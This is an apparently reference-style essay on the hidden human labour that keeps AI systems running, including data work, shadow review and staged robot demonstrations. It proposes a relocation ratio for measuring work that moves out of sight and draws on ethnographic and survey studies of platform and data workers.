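# Hidden human labour in AI institutions: whether dependence on people can be moved out of sight, and how to find it

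## What human dependency is, and what it means for work to move out of sight

Hidden human labour is work that people do to keep an AI system functioning without its users, buyers or regulators noticing. Data workers write, label and rate the examples that developers use to train a model. Reviewers check the model's output, engineers restart the system when it fails, and clerks and customers correct its mistakes. The idea is older than current AI systems. Amazon named Mechanical Turk, its online marketplace for very small tasks, after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player inside, as Tubaro, Casilli and Coville recount in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020). The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" for work that people do but customers believe is automated.

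Hidden labour becomes a pressing concern when an organisation reports that it has taken a person out of a process. For example, an insurer might stop asking its staff to approve each payment that a model proposes. Its records would then show no human in the process, and that might be accurate. But contractors in another country might now be checking the doubtful payments, or policyholders might be spending their own time on the phone getting wrong ones corrected.

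Human dependency is the degree to which a system's output would stop or get worse if particular people stopped working. Organisations seldom measure it. They usually count human-in-the-loop events, which are recorded moments when a person approves, corrects or takes over from an AI system. *Molecular LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for chemistry, proposes a typical version, the number of mandatory human gates divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the software firm Zafin's agent system, people had to step in 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of 2. Neither measure accounts for how long an intervention takes, so a click on "approve" counts the same as an afternoon of rewriting. Corrections that nobody logs are not counted at all.

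Relocated labour is human work that has moved from a visible step to people outside the usual count. The audit boundary is the line between work that is counted and work that isn't. Not all unseen work is relocated. If the insurer's contractors were already labelling claims forms before the approvals stopped, their hours are invisible work, but only an increase in those hours could be relocated labour.

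### Why hours are a poor guide to dependency

Suppose only one engineer understands the server on which the insurer's model runs, and she spends an hour a month on it. If she leaves, the system stops at the next fault and stays down until somebody else has learned it. Over a year, the insurer also buys a thousand hours of labelling from two hundred people on a platform, any one of whom could quit without the insurer noticing. The engineer works about 1 per cent of the total hours but accounts for most of the insurer's dependency on people.

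Economists call a production process "Leontief" when more of one input cannot make up for a lack of another, so the scarcest input sets the output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of interdependent steps with this structure. The paper examines which steps a firm will hand to AI and does not study hidden labour, but the structure explains the engineer's position, because a step that takes a minute can hold up every step after it.

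Market evidence gives some support to the labellers' side of the comparison. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing platform workers. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, ended its hourly programme in Venezuela in 2021 and left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, while Scale AI kept recruiting elsewhere. A designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour lost the project, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16. Buyers evidently thought they could do without these particular people, but the closures don't show whether the quality of the data held up.

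Because the definition refers to *particular people*, dependency has to be judged for a specific group, and it changes with the group's size. The insurer can do without any one labeller, and perhaps without a whole country's labellers, but not without all of them. Dependency also varies with the length of the absence. A trained model keeps working after its labellers leave and gets worse only as the world comes to differ from its training data. Replaceability varies with skill as well. According to Infobae, Scale AI's platform Outlier now advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to evaluate AI answers, against up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Pay is a rough sign of scarcity at best, since it also reflects local wages and bargaining power, but a platform would have more trouble replacing two hundred cardiologists than two hundred people who draw boxes around cars.

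One alternative is to measure the human contribution by results. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a Human Reliance Index, which compares the quality of what a person and an AI system produce together with a baseline for the AI alone. Near zero, the person adds little. Below zero, the pair does worse than the AI alone, even if the person works long hours. The index comes closer to measuring dependency than hours worked do, though the paper applies it only to a simulation. It would still miss the engineer, whose contribution is zero in any month without a fault. The baseline is also doubtful if unseen people are supporting the AI that is supposedly working alone.

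### Four things that can happen to a visible step

When an organisation removes a human step, the work may end, shrink, move or grow.

Dependence on people for a step ends when nobody anywhere has to do that step. The step may have been a formality, as when a clerk approved every payment the model proposed and never read one. Or the machine may have become good enough to do it. Tubaro and colleagues give the example of telling a dog from another animal in a photograph, which once required many human labels and which computers now do well. They add that demand for labels continued, and clients began to order more detailed work, such as assigning every pixel of a street scene to an object.

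One factory is a clear case of human work shrinking. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stage of motor production where one operator ran a dipping machine, soldered cables by hand and inspected the finished motors, in a cycle of about 319 seconds. Soldering took 162.8 seconds, or 51 per cent of the cycle. After a robot took over the soldering, the operator no longer had to stay at the station continuously, but still loaded and unloaded material, got the machine running again when it stopped, and inspected the motors. Human work fell by somewhat less than the soldering time, and the rest stayed with the same operator in the same place, where anyone looking at the line could see it.

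Work moves when somebody outside the count takes it up, but if you look only at the step that was removed, the work seems to have ended. For that reason *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which models what happens when AI agents replace human checkpoints, gives each case an identifier and follows it across teams and suppliers. The model separates the hours people spend on cases the agent hands back, ordinary review of cases it keeps, additional rework, and recurring upkeep of the whole arrangement. The paper also corrects the common mistake of reading an agent's success rate as the share of labour it removes. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims take six minutes each and the other 20 take an hour each, for a total of 28 hours. An agent that settles the 80 easy claims succeeds 80 per cent of the time but removes at most 8 hours, or 29 per cent of the labour, and the hours people spend on review, rework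 and upkeep must be subtracted from that saving.

Growth in human work is the least intuitive outcome. In the opinion post *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Bhasker (2026) argues that older office systems could go no faster than the people who moved information between them, whereas an AI system can produce thousands of recommendations an hour. If people must still check a large share of these, the checking can take more work than the task it replaced. Bhasker offers no measurements. The comparison also has to hold output constant, a condition she leaves implicit, because extra checking is no sign of failure if it comes from handling ten times the business.

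Real cases mix these outcomes. An office may end a third of the work, keep a little and send the rest to a contractor. Its managers may believe that all of it has ended.

### Where the work can go

Work can move to before, during or after the system's use. It can also move outside the organisation. This last kind of move can overlap with the others, because it concerns who does the work, while they concern when it is done. For example, a customer who spots a wrong payment and disputes it is working after use and outside the organisation.

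Before use, people do data work, which means collecting, labelling, writing, rating and checking the material on which developers train and test a system. An office that removes an approval step often needs more of this work, because the model must now avoid the errors the approver used to catch. During use, people provide remote assistance, guiding a vehicle or robot from elsewhere, and shadow review, checking a system's output without users, buyers or regulators hearing about it. After use, people do cleanup work, finding and repairing errors in output that has already gone out. Customers, volunteers and other firms outside the organisation also receive faulty documents and correct them at their own expense.

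Tubaro and colleagues give the best-known account of some of this work. In 2017 and 2018 they studied people in France who did very small paid tasks through online platforms, using a questionnaire with 908 complete responses, interviews with workers and clients, and an inventory of the platforms. They found that workers play three roles. In *preparation*, they generate and annotate data before a model learns from it, for example by reading sentences aloud to train a voice assistant. In *verification*, they check what a finished system produces. One interviewee spent six months checking a virtual assistant's transcriptions against recordings of its users and correcting the errors. The users did not know about her, so this was shadow review. In *impersonation*, a person does work that the customer believes the machine is doing, either for the whole service or when the algorithm gets stuck.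 As of May 2019, Google's telephone assistant Duplex, which books restaurant tables, relied on people for up to a quarter of its calls.

These roles overlap. Corrections from verification become training data, and someone who fixes a system's errors in real time is both verifying and impersonating. Something similar still happens at much larger firms. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), from leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts after the system has been used, to improve the next version of OpenAI's models.

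The three roles leave out much of the work, mainly because the researchers studied platform workers. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) also includes the employees of outsourcing companies, some of whom stay for years and specialise, and the in-house staff and private platforms of large technology firms. It sorts the institutions into six kinds, according to whether the workers are employees or a dispersed crowd, whether the supplier is outside the AI company or part of it, and whether an outside supplier specialises in AI. These distinctions matter to an auditor because wages and platform fees appear in different sets of books. Like the three roles, the typology covers only data work, so it leaves out on-call engineers.

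Both schemes also leave out people who work around a system where it operates. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) sums up fieldwork by Fox and colleagues (2023) at two sites of waste labour, where workers continually calibrated, troubleshot and repaired AI systems to make up for what the systems failed to do. Fox and colleagues call this patchwork. The schemes leave out customers and volunteers too, who have no task on a platform and no pay. The French fieldwork also predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Preparation now often means writing a prompt, scoring two model answers against a list of criteria and explaining which is better, as La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes it. Outlier, where people do this work, claims more than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries.

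### The relocation ratio

To say how much of a removed step has moved, one can divide the increase in uncounted human hours by the decrease in counted ones:

relocation ratio = (uncounted hours after − uncounted hours before) ÷ (counted hours before − counted hours after), for the same output

The ratio is this reference's own measure, not one established in the research literature. At zero, no work has moved out of sight; it has either ended or visibly shrunk. Between zero and one, some work has moved out of sight, but total hours have fallen. At one, total hours are unchanged, and the apparent saving comes entirely from leaving the moved work out of the count. Above one, total hours have risen. If counted hours have not fallen, the ratio is meaningless, and the change in total hours is used instead.

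Staff at a hypothetical claims office spend 1,000 hours on approvals for 10,000 claims, or six minutes a claim. The office then drops the approvals and lets a model decide.

| Work | Where it falls | Hours before | Hours after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff approvals | in the count | 1,000 | 0 |
| Labelling of past claims | before use | 0 | 100 |
| Contractor review | during use | 0 | 250 |
| Cleanup of wrong decisions | after use | 0 | 150 |
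| Customers' time on disputes | outside the organisation | 0 | 100 |
| All human work | | 1,000 | 600 |

Visible events fall from 10,000 to none, but human hours fall by only 40 per cent, so the relocation ratio is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. The office has saved a respectable amount of labour, but less than half of what its log implies.

This calculation is modelled on one from climate policy. When one country taxes carbon, factories may move to a country that does not. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The uncounted hours correspond to foreign emissions and the approvals to domestic ones. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* explains that economists also separate the emissions within a country's borders from those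 produced anywhere in the world to satisfy its demand. For the claims office, the equivalent distinction is between hours on its own payroll and hours per claim, whoever works them.

The International Energy Agency's definition of carbon leakage, quoted in CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, counts only increases in emissions that *result from* the policy. The same has to hold for labour. If the contractor's hours were rising anyway, the ratio overstates how much the missing approvals added to them. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries and found a median of about 3 per cent and an average of 14 per cent, so most cases leaked little and a minority leaked heavily. Relocated labour may be just as uneven, in which case a single average for "AI" would be almost no use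 to a buyer judging a particular product.

The ratio also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports that forward-looking studies estimate lower leakage when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. In the claims office, an auditor who also reads supplier invoices will find the labelling and the contractor review. Counted hours then fall from 1,000 to 350, uncounted hours rise by 250, and the ratio drops from 0.6 to about 0.38, although people still do the same 600 hours of work. A ratio reported without its audit boundary is therefore close to worthless, because an organisation can honestly improve its figure just by counting more people. The period matters as well. If the 100 hours of labelling will also serve the next 10,000 claims, only 50 belong to this batch and the original ratio becomes 0.55.

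The comparison with carbon fails in one respect. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but an hour of a claims specialist's time is not equivalent to an hour that a sick policyholder spends on hold, and adding the two together hides who lost time to make the saving possible. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) requires a gain from AI to remain after review, rework, recovery and the mental burden on workers are counted, and hours are a poor measure of mental burden.

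The table also doesn't show how much the office depends on each group. If the contractor's reviewers stayed at home, wrong payments would go out the same day. If the labellers stayed at home, it might be months before a new claims form exposed the gap. If customers stopped disputing errors, the office's figures would not get any worse, because the errors would go uncorrected. Finding out which groups the office relies on requires a withdrawal test, which means observing what fails when a group is absent. The group that works the most hours is not necessarily the one whose absence does the most damage.

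## Why removing a human step may move the work

The claims office example is hypothetical, and it doesn't explain why people would still work 600 hours after a model has taken over the approvals. Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists have offered explanations since at least the 1980s. Designers automate the steps they can specify and leave people the rest. People then make up for the machine's mistakes, and builders and managers don't record much of that effort as work. Organisations also benefit when their records show fewer people, so they have little reason to look for this unrecorded work. Economists can answer that some work does end and need not reappear elsewhere.

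### What designers leave to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. What remains may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose with human abilities in mind. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

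Monitoring an automated process and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, but someone who has spent a long time only watching may overshoot and need further corrections. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

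Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators then spend time in a simulator instead of at the controls, and a log of interventions won't record it. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The insurer could face the same problem. Its best judges of doubtful claims learned the job by approving ordinary ones, and once the model approves all the ordinary claims, new staff can't learn that way. The insurer would then spend fewer hours on claims but depend more heavily on a few experienced people.

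She argued cautiously that taking away the easy parts of a job "can" make the difficult parts more difficult. The experiments she cited had mixed results. In one, Ephrath found that a system performed worse with computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, Ephrath and Young found that an autopilot helped in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. She wanted some emergencies handled without an operator. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a plant is simple and cheap, and where a failure unfolds in seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, whatever it cost. She did not count hours, so her argument is a reason to expect leftover work but not an estimate of how much.

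The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* that machines seem competent because the people around them repair their failures, usually without noticing. If you divide 7 by 11 on a cheap calculator and multiply the result by 11, the display may show 6.9999996. You read it as 7 and credit the calculator with the right answer. People also do this when they make sense of a garbled transcript from speech-recognition software. A survey will miss repairs that people don't notice making, and a test of what the machine does "on its own" may include them.

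The calculator example also shows a limit of the argument. A person has to read 6.9999996 as 7, but this takes almost no time or effort. Manufacturers can build the rounding into the calculator, and engineers can often automate a repair that they can describe exactly. The argument is stronger when the repair requires knowing what somebody meant.

### Work that nobody calls work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement using knowledge collected from specialists. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence*, Forsythe (1993) reported that these builders used the word "work" very selectively and systematically left out parts of their own labour when they described what they did. They were just as selective when they studied the experts, so their programs held an incomplete version of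 what the experts knew and failed in real situations. The builders saw these failures as purely technical, but Forsythe thought the builders' unspoken assumptions were partly to blame.

Bainbridge's designer knows which tasks he has failed to automate, but Forsythe's builders did not know what they had left out, so the missing work would have surprised whoever used the system. An insurer, for example, might describe approval as comparing a claim with a policy, and forget that its clerks also recognised the garages that inflate their bills. Once clerks no longer approve claims, somebody has to catch those bills later or the insurer has to pay them. Forsythe studied one community of builders, and current models learn from thousands of past decisions, so they can pick up habits that no clerk would have mentioned in an interview, although they can't learn from phone calls that no clerk wrote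 down.

Visibility also depends on the observer. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible, because people see work only through indicators, and different observers use different ones. A summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations lists the three situations they discussed. Sometimes people see the product but not the worker, as when a user reads a transcript that somebody has corrected by hand. Sometimes they see the worker but not the product, as when people in a control room can see Bainbridge's operator but not the accidents the operator prevents. And sometimes they see neither, as when a contractor abroad stops a wrong payment before it goes out.

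So work can drop out of sight without anyone concealing it. When the insurer's managers dropped the approvals, they also stopped keeping the log they used to see human checking. The contractors are still visible to their own supervisor and to the accountant who pays the invoice. An auditor therefore has to ask who can't see the work and who already has a record of it.

### New tasks, free labour and patches

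Gray and Suri argued in their book *Ghost Work* that each advance in automation creates new tasks for people, most of them temporary. When engineers extend what a machine can do, new cases arise that it can't handle, and people handle them until engineers automate those too and the cycle repeats. Gray and Suri called this the paradox of automation's last mile. The move to more detailed labels that Tubaro and colleagues described fits the pattern. However, this is a generalisation from past technologies, and each new round of tasks could be smaller than the last.

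Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and society, coined the term "heteromation" to describe another reason companies keep people involved. They described it as a third stage in the division of labour. In automation, the machine takes over the task. In augmentation, it helps a person do it. In heteromation, a company earns money from cheap or free labour in a computer network, often by passing essential tasks to the system's users. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists examples such as self-checkouts, self-booking systems and customer service in which you solve the problem yourself. Shoppers scan their own groceries because their time costs the shop nothing, whether or not a machine could do the scanning. Better technology might therefore end the leftover tasks Bainbridge described, but not necessarily these.

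Household technology had a similar effect. In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that it relieved servants, husbands and children of their chores but left the housewife with as much to do as before. Once families had cars, for example, shops could stop delivering, and she did the driving instead. The sociologist Antonio Casilli cites Cowan's book in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

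Paid labour can move for the same reason. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) recounts Harry Braverman's argument from the 1970s that managers break complex jobs into narrow, repetitive steps because these need less training and cost less. Automation can give managers an opportunity to do this. An insurer that replaces a trained claims clerk with a model and three low-paid checkers may save money without reducing the hours of human work.

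The patchwork that Fox and colleagues described consists of small acts of help on the spot. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of shop work, describes a worker mopping up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind, and another turning a bottle so that a recycling robot can grip it. Gray and Suri expected individual tasks to be temporary, but Fox and colleagues observed that temporary fixes build up into lasting arrangements, according to *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*. Fox and colleagues also observed that a patch hides the fault it makes up for, and so hides the worker. A manager who never sees the robot drop a bottle has no reason to ask an engineer to improve its grip, so the worker's help can remain necessary.

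*Pseudo-Automation* adds that moving work to customers changes the jobs of the staff who remain. Shop workers spend more time supervising customers, enforcing rules, correcting mistakes and dealing with the arguments that result. The payroll includes these hours, but nothing links them to the machine that made them necessary.

### When the count becomes a target

None of these explanations requires anyone to hide anything, but the incentive argument adds a motive. Investors, buyers and regulators mostly can't watch an AI company at work, so they judge it by indicators such as headcount or how often a person has to step in. If they favour companies with fewer visible people, managers will try to lower those numbers. Managers can end the work or move it where the indicator doesn't count it, and moving it is often quicker. When they move it, the indicator falls more than the company's dependence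 on people does. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The evidence for the argument is mostly testimony from critics. Casilli told the journalist Martijn Arets that large technology companies prefer not to talk about the people behind their systems, because doing so undermines the story that AI is truly intelligent. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that claims about how much labour AI saves leave out the people who collect, clean and label its data, while managers use AI to justify layoffs elsewhere. Katya Klinova, who worked on labour at the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* that AI's builders seemed to pursue "pure artificiality" and to care above all about beating human performance. None of this evidence measures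 how investors or buyers react when they learn how many people are involved.

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, spent two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Field operators in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots with controllers, ready to steer them. Their job included staying out of sight, so they hid in nearby buildings during deliveries and came out only when a customer was struggling to collect an order. By Cheon and Shin's account, the government also had a stake in making the robots look autonomous, as it exempted them from some rules and used such districts to display national technological ability. A regulator who wants a technology to succeed may be as happy as the company for the operators to stay hidden.

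A company that moves checking to a contractor still has to pay for the work, so it has a reason to end it. It has much less reason when it doesn't pay for the work. Couriers in Seoul used to walk into shops and pick up orders, but with delivery robots, shop staff had to carry the food out, load it and confirm the delivery in a separate app. The robot company did not have to pay for that time. The incentive argument therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting work to move to customers and other businesses than to paid contractors.

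Bainbridge noted that the public may refuse to accept a high-risk system with no human component. A company that faces such a public, or a regulator who insists on a human reviewer, benefits from employing someone who approves everything, and its count of human steps will then overstate how much it depends on people. Rani and Williams (2026) argue in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* that most AI legislation protects the users of finished products and ignores the labour that goes into making them. A company under such rules has reason to show its reviewers but none to mention its labellers, so the count can also leave people out.

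### The case that work can simply end

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, in increasing order of people's advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, and people do the rest. Automation raises the threshold and takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect). Cheaper production can increase output, and with it the demand for people in the tasks they keep. New tasks that people do better than machines extend the list and give people more work (the reinstatement effect).

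In the simplest version, each new task makes an old one obsolete, so the list always has length one, and spending divides equally among the tasks. Workers' share of income is then N − I. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.6, so workers receive 40 per cent. If I rises to 0.8, their share halves, and output would have to double to keep total wages the same. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, workers' share recovers only to 30 per cent. The arithmetic does not require N to rise when I does. Acemoglu and Restrepo described a possible correction, in which automation makes labour cheaper and so makes it more profitable to invent tasks for people, but it works only under certain conditions. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimated that reinstatement roughly made up for displacement in the United States during the four decades after the Second World War, but fell short after 1987.

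Automation can eliminate human work as well as move it, but the hidden-labour literature sometimes treats work as if it could only be moved. When the robot took over soldering in the motor factory, nobody elsewhere began soldering. The evidence also has a selection problem, because ethnographers study places where there are workers to watch and cannot observe tasks that nobody does any more. Their studies can show that work gets moved, but not how often this happens.

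Hidden labour creates a problem for anyone who uses the task model to interpret data. If a contractor in another country checks every decision the insurer's model makes, the insurer's payroll will make it look as if a machine has taken over the task. National statistics count the work of a contractor in the same country, though under another industry, but not that of a contractor abroad or a customer who spends an evening disputing a payment. Some apparent displacement may therefore be relocation, and the error grows with the share of the work that goes overseas or to unpaid people.

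*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) makes a second complaint, about studies that infer a change in employment from a machine's ability to do certain tasks. It cites Hadjimichael and Tsoukas, who argue that professionals need more knowledge of their work's context when they have to judge an AI system's predictions. A program may identify a skin cancer without understanding the diagnosis, and a doctor still has to decide what it means for the patient. This is a good reason not to subtract tasks from a job as if they were independent, but it doesn't show that the remaining judgement takes as long as the task the machine took over.

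### Whether AI will stay dependent on people

Arets opens *The myth of automation*, an article about his podcast interview with Casilli, by claiming that AI "is and will remain dependent on human labour". Casilli makes a narrower claim in the interview. He says that data work will remain necessary as long as people continue to develop AI, because they must keep training the systems, adapting them to customers' new requirements and checking them for errors.

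The narrower claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much human work is needed. If developers train a model once and it then handles a hundred million requests, the human time per request may be close to nothing, even though the model could not exist without human work. Some developers also already have models do part of the labelling and rating. Casilli's reasons are strongest for products that change constantly, and they hardly apply to a system that an organisation installs and leaves alone.

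Casilli also objects to forecasts that break a profession into tasks, find that AI could do 60 per cent of them and conclude that the job will disappear. He says employees often just get new tasks. This is a fair criticism of the studies he mentions, which predicted that robots would replace almost half of all jobs, but it does not apply to Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose model includes new tasks. Casilli and the economists largely agree that new tasks appear, but they disagree about whether there are enough to make up for the old ones and whether anyone counts them. A new task is also different from relocated labour. A former claims clerk who now designs insurance products has new work, and her old work may have ended rather than moved elsewhere.

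Casilli's other evidence is that global unemployment has not risen and that people work more than ever. That counts against predictions of mass unemployment, but it can't show whether a particular step ended or moved. If the insurer's approval work had disappeared and the clerks had found jobs in hospitals, total employment would be the same as if the work had moved.

In their 2026 article, Rani and Williams, who work at the International Labour Organization but write in a personal capacity, apply Ekbia and Nardi's term heteromation to AI as a whole. They describe the stages at which people contribute, from data work and remote assistance to doctors' validation of a medical system's recommendations, and conclude that human input is AI's "lifeline".

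Their survey of stages shows that people take part throughout. The claim that AI systems depend on these people is stronger, and their medical example comes closest to supporting it. They report that developers often cut costs by sending medical images to crowd workers with no specialist training, which lowers accuracy and can lead to wrong diagnoses. If so, the quality of a diagnostic system depends on who labelled its images, and a developer can't replace trained annotators with just anyone. This is good evidence that the work matters, but it doesn't show whether next year's system will need more or less of it, or whether the labelling replaced any step that a hospital had removed.

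### When each side would be right

For a step that an organisation has removed completely, with no uncounted work beforehand, the relocation ratio breaks down into three kinds of human time:

relocation ratio = (preparation time ÷ number of cases + share checked × time per check + share wrong × time to put right) ÷ time the step used to take

In the claims office, 100 hours of labelling for 10,000 claims comes to 0.6 minutes a claim. If contractors check one claim in four and spend six minutes on each, that adds an average of 1.5 minutes a claim. If one claim in twenty is wrong, and staff and customers together spend half an hour correcting it, that adds another 1.5. The total is then 3.6 minutes a claim, compared with the six minutes an approval used to take, so the ratio is again 0.6.

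The economists' prediction holds if all three kinds of time shrink. If only the volume grew, so that the same labels served 100,000 claims, the ratio would fall only to 0.51, because checking and correction grow with the number of claims. But if contractors also needed to check only one claim in a hundred, and only one in a thousand went wrong, the ratio would fall to 0.025 and the work would effectively have ended. This is most likely where cases are alike, the world changes slowly, and failures cost little or are easy to stop automatically.

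Casilli's prediction holds if preparation never finishes. An insurer that changes its policies every month must keep paying for new labels and can't spread the cost of the old ones over more claims. Bainbridge's prediction holds if the remaining errors become harder to fix as they become rarer. If the model's error rate falls from one in twenty to one in forty, but each error takes an hour to fix instead of half an hour because staff are out of practice, people spend as much time on corrections as before. Heteromation and the incentive argument apply where the people who check and correct the output cost the organisation nothing, since it then gains little by reducing their time.

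Both sides could be right about the same system, because the economists are mainly concerned with how much labour is used, while Casilli, Rani and Williams are mainly concerned with whether AI can do without it. Even at a ratio of 0.025, the claims office would still depend on its few remaining contractors if nobody else could spot a fraudulent claim.

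## Fieldwork and worker testimony

Anyone adding up the time people spend preparing, checking and correcting an AI system's output must first find those people. A company's accounts are a poor place to look because they leave out unpaid hours and may show a supplier's staff only as the total on an invoice. The workers know what they did and roughly how long it took.

Researchers reach hidden workers in several ways. Ethnographers spend months among a group of workers, watching and talking to them. Survey researchers ask a larger number of people the same questions and count the answers. In a workers' inquiry, workers choose the questions and interview their own colleagues.

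### Platform workers in Bangladesh

In *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) studied Bangladeshis who find paid tasks through online platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toloka. They did eight months of fieldwork in three periods between May 2024 and August 2025, at six sites in Dhaka and one in Jashore.

The researchers first had to find people who are not listed in any register. They approached computer training centres and a rural development organisation, handed out flyers, posted on social media and asked participants to suggest others. They then sat in on 18 training sessions of three to four hours each and took notes on what the trainers taught. They interviewed 34 people in Bengali, for 45 minutes to an hour each, about how they had started, how they learned and what had gone wrong, and wrote short biographies of three of them. Two researchers read the transcripts, labelled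 passages by topic, such as trouble with identity checks or payment, and grouped the labels into themes.

An auditor who relied on a platform's records would miss much of what the researchers found. One man had opened his account while under 18, using his older brother's identity card. Another worked through a friend's computer in the United States, with the friend's phone number and bank details, because clients paid an apparently American worker far more. A trainer had five people working under him. An auditor who counted accounts would therefore get the number of workers wrong, and would place some in the wrong country. Workers also hid phone numbers in screenshots so that clients could pay them directly and avoid the platform's 20 per cent fee. The platform had no record of work done for clients who had moved off it.

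Clients also kept workers out of sight. In 14 cases they bought work and barred the worker from mentioning it. Participants said clients had pressed six of them to sign non-disclosure agreements, offered nine extra money to stay anonymous, and threatened eight with legal action for putting finished work in their portfolios.

Rahman and Sultana also found machine work that a client took for human work. A woman who sold transcription would upload a recording to YouTube, download the automatic captions, correct the grammar and send the result to the client. A job that used to take her two to three hours now took 20 to 30 minutes. An auditor who multiplied her number of jobs by the time typing takes would overstate her hours at least fourfold. If the client wanted a human transcript to test speech-recognition software, they would be comparing one machine's output with another's.

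Only 15 of the 34 participants did data annotation. Others designed logos, built websites or typed data, and much of that work may never have been used in an AI system. The study is therefore better evidence of how platform work is left out of the records than of how much of it supports AI.

### Off camera in a robotics laboratory

Accounts of AI can leave out highly trained staff too. For *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (2024), Xu and Hauser spent a year observing an engineering laboratory at a large North American university. They made 45 visits of two to five hours, followed 16 roboticists on two projects and interviewed seven of them. They then shared their findings with the participants, and with roboticists outside the study, to check that the portrayal was fair.

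One project was a humanoid robot called Dra. Before Dra cooked instant noodles for a demonstration video, the roboticists opened the packet and carried the water, then stayed off camera until the video had shown Dra cooking. Viewers would see a robot making a meal, with no sign that people had done the parts it couldn't do.

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a later first-person essay that draws on the same research, describes the labour that came before the filming. Dra failed for months to take the cap off a bottle, and the night it succeeded became one second of video. Repairs often took several people between several days and two weeks. One engineer called this work "tinkering", and the team considered failure too ordinary to mention to outsiders. Forsythe's builders of expert systems also left out parts of their own labour when they described their work. The engineers here seem to have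 done so partly because they had got used to that labour. An auditor who only asked them what they did might never hear about the repairs.

The essay also describes a conference where a speaker asked his robot for a hug and an operator, out of sight, moved it using a headset and a remote control. In the essay's account of a robot race, two engineers supported a frame that would catch the robot if it fell, and two more steered it. The camera operator kept all four out of the picture.

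The months of failed attempts and the repairs are development work, and most of it could end once the robot works reliably. The hug, however, will need an operator every time unless somebody automates the movement. The essay concludes that machine autonomy in general is a performance, but one university laboratory and a few public demonstrations can't support so broad a claim about products in daily use. Nobody in the laboratory had removed a human step either, so there was no earlier work that could have moved elsewhere.

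### A data worker's task

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them on Zoom for about an hour each. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), quotes the workers at length, so readers can follow a task from start to finish.

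Kirn Gill II rates search results for Google, but his employer is the outsourcing company Telus. He sees results for the same search from two versions of Google's algorithm side by side, and is told to judge how well each set meets the user's needs and how good the pages are. Instructions often cause trouble. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of unusable work.

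A rater's output is small, perhaps a ranking or a set of scores. A worker at another supplier, GlobalLogic, scored a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance. Image labellers draw shapes on pictures. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller who outlined wounds on photographs of dead people so that developers could train a model on them.

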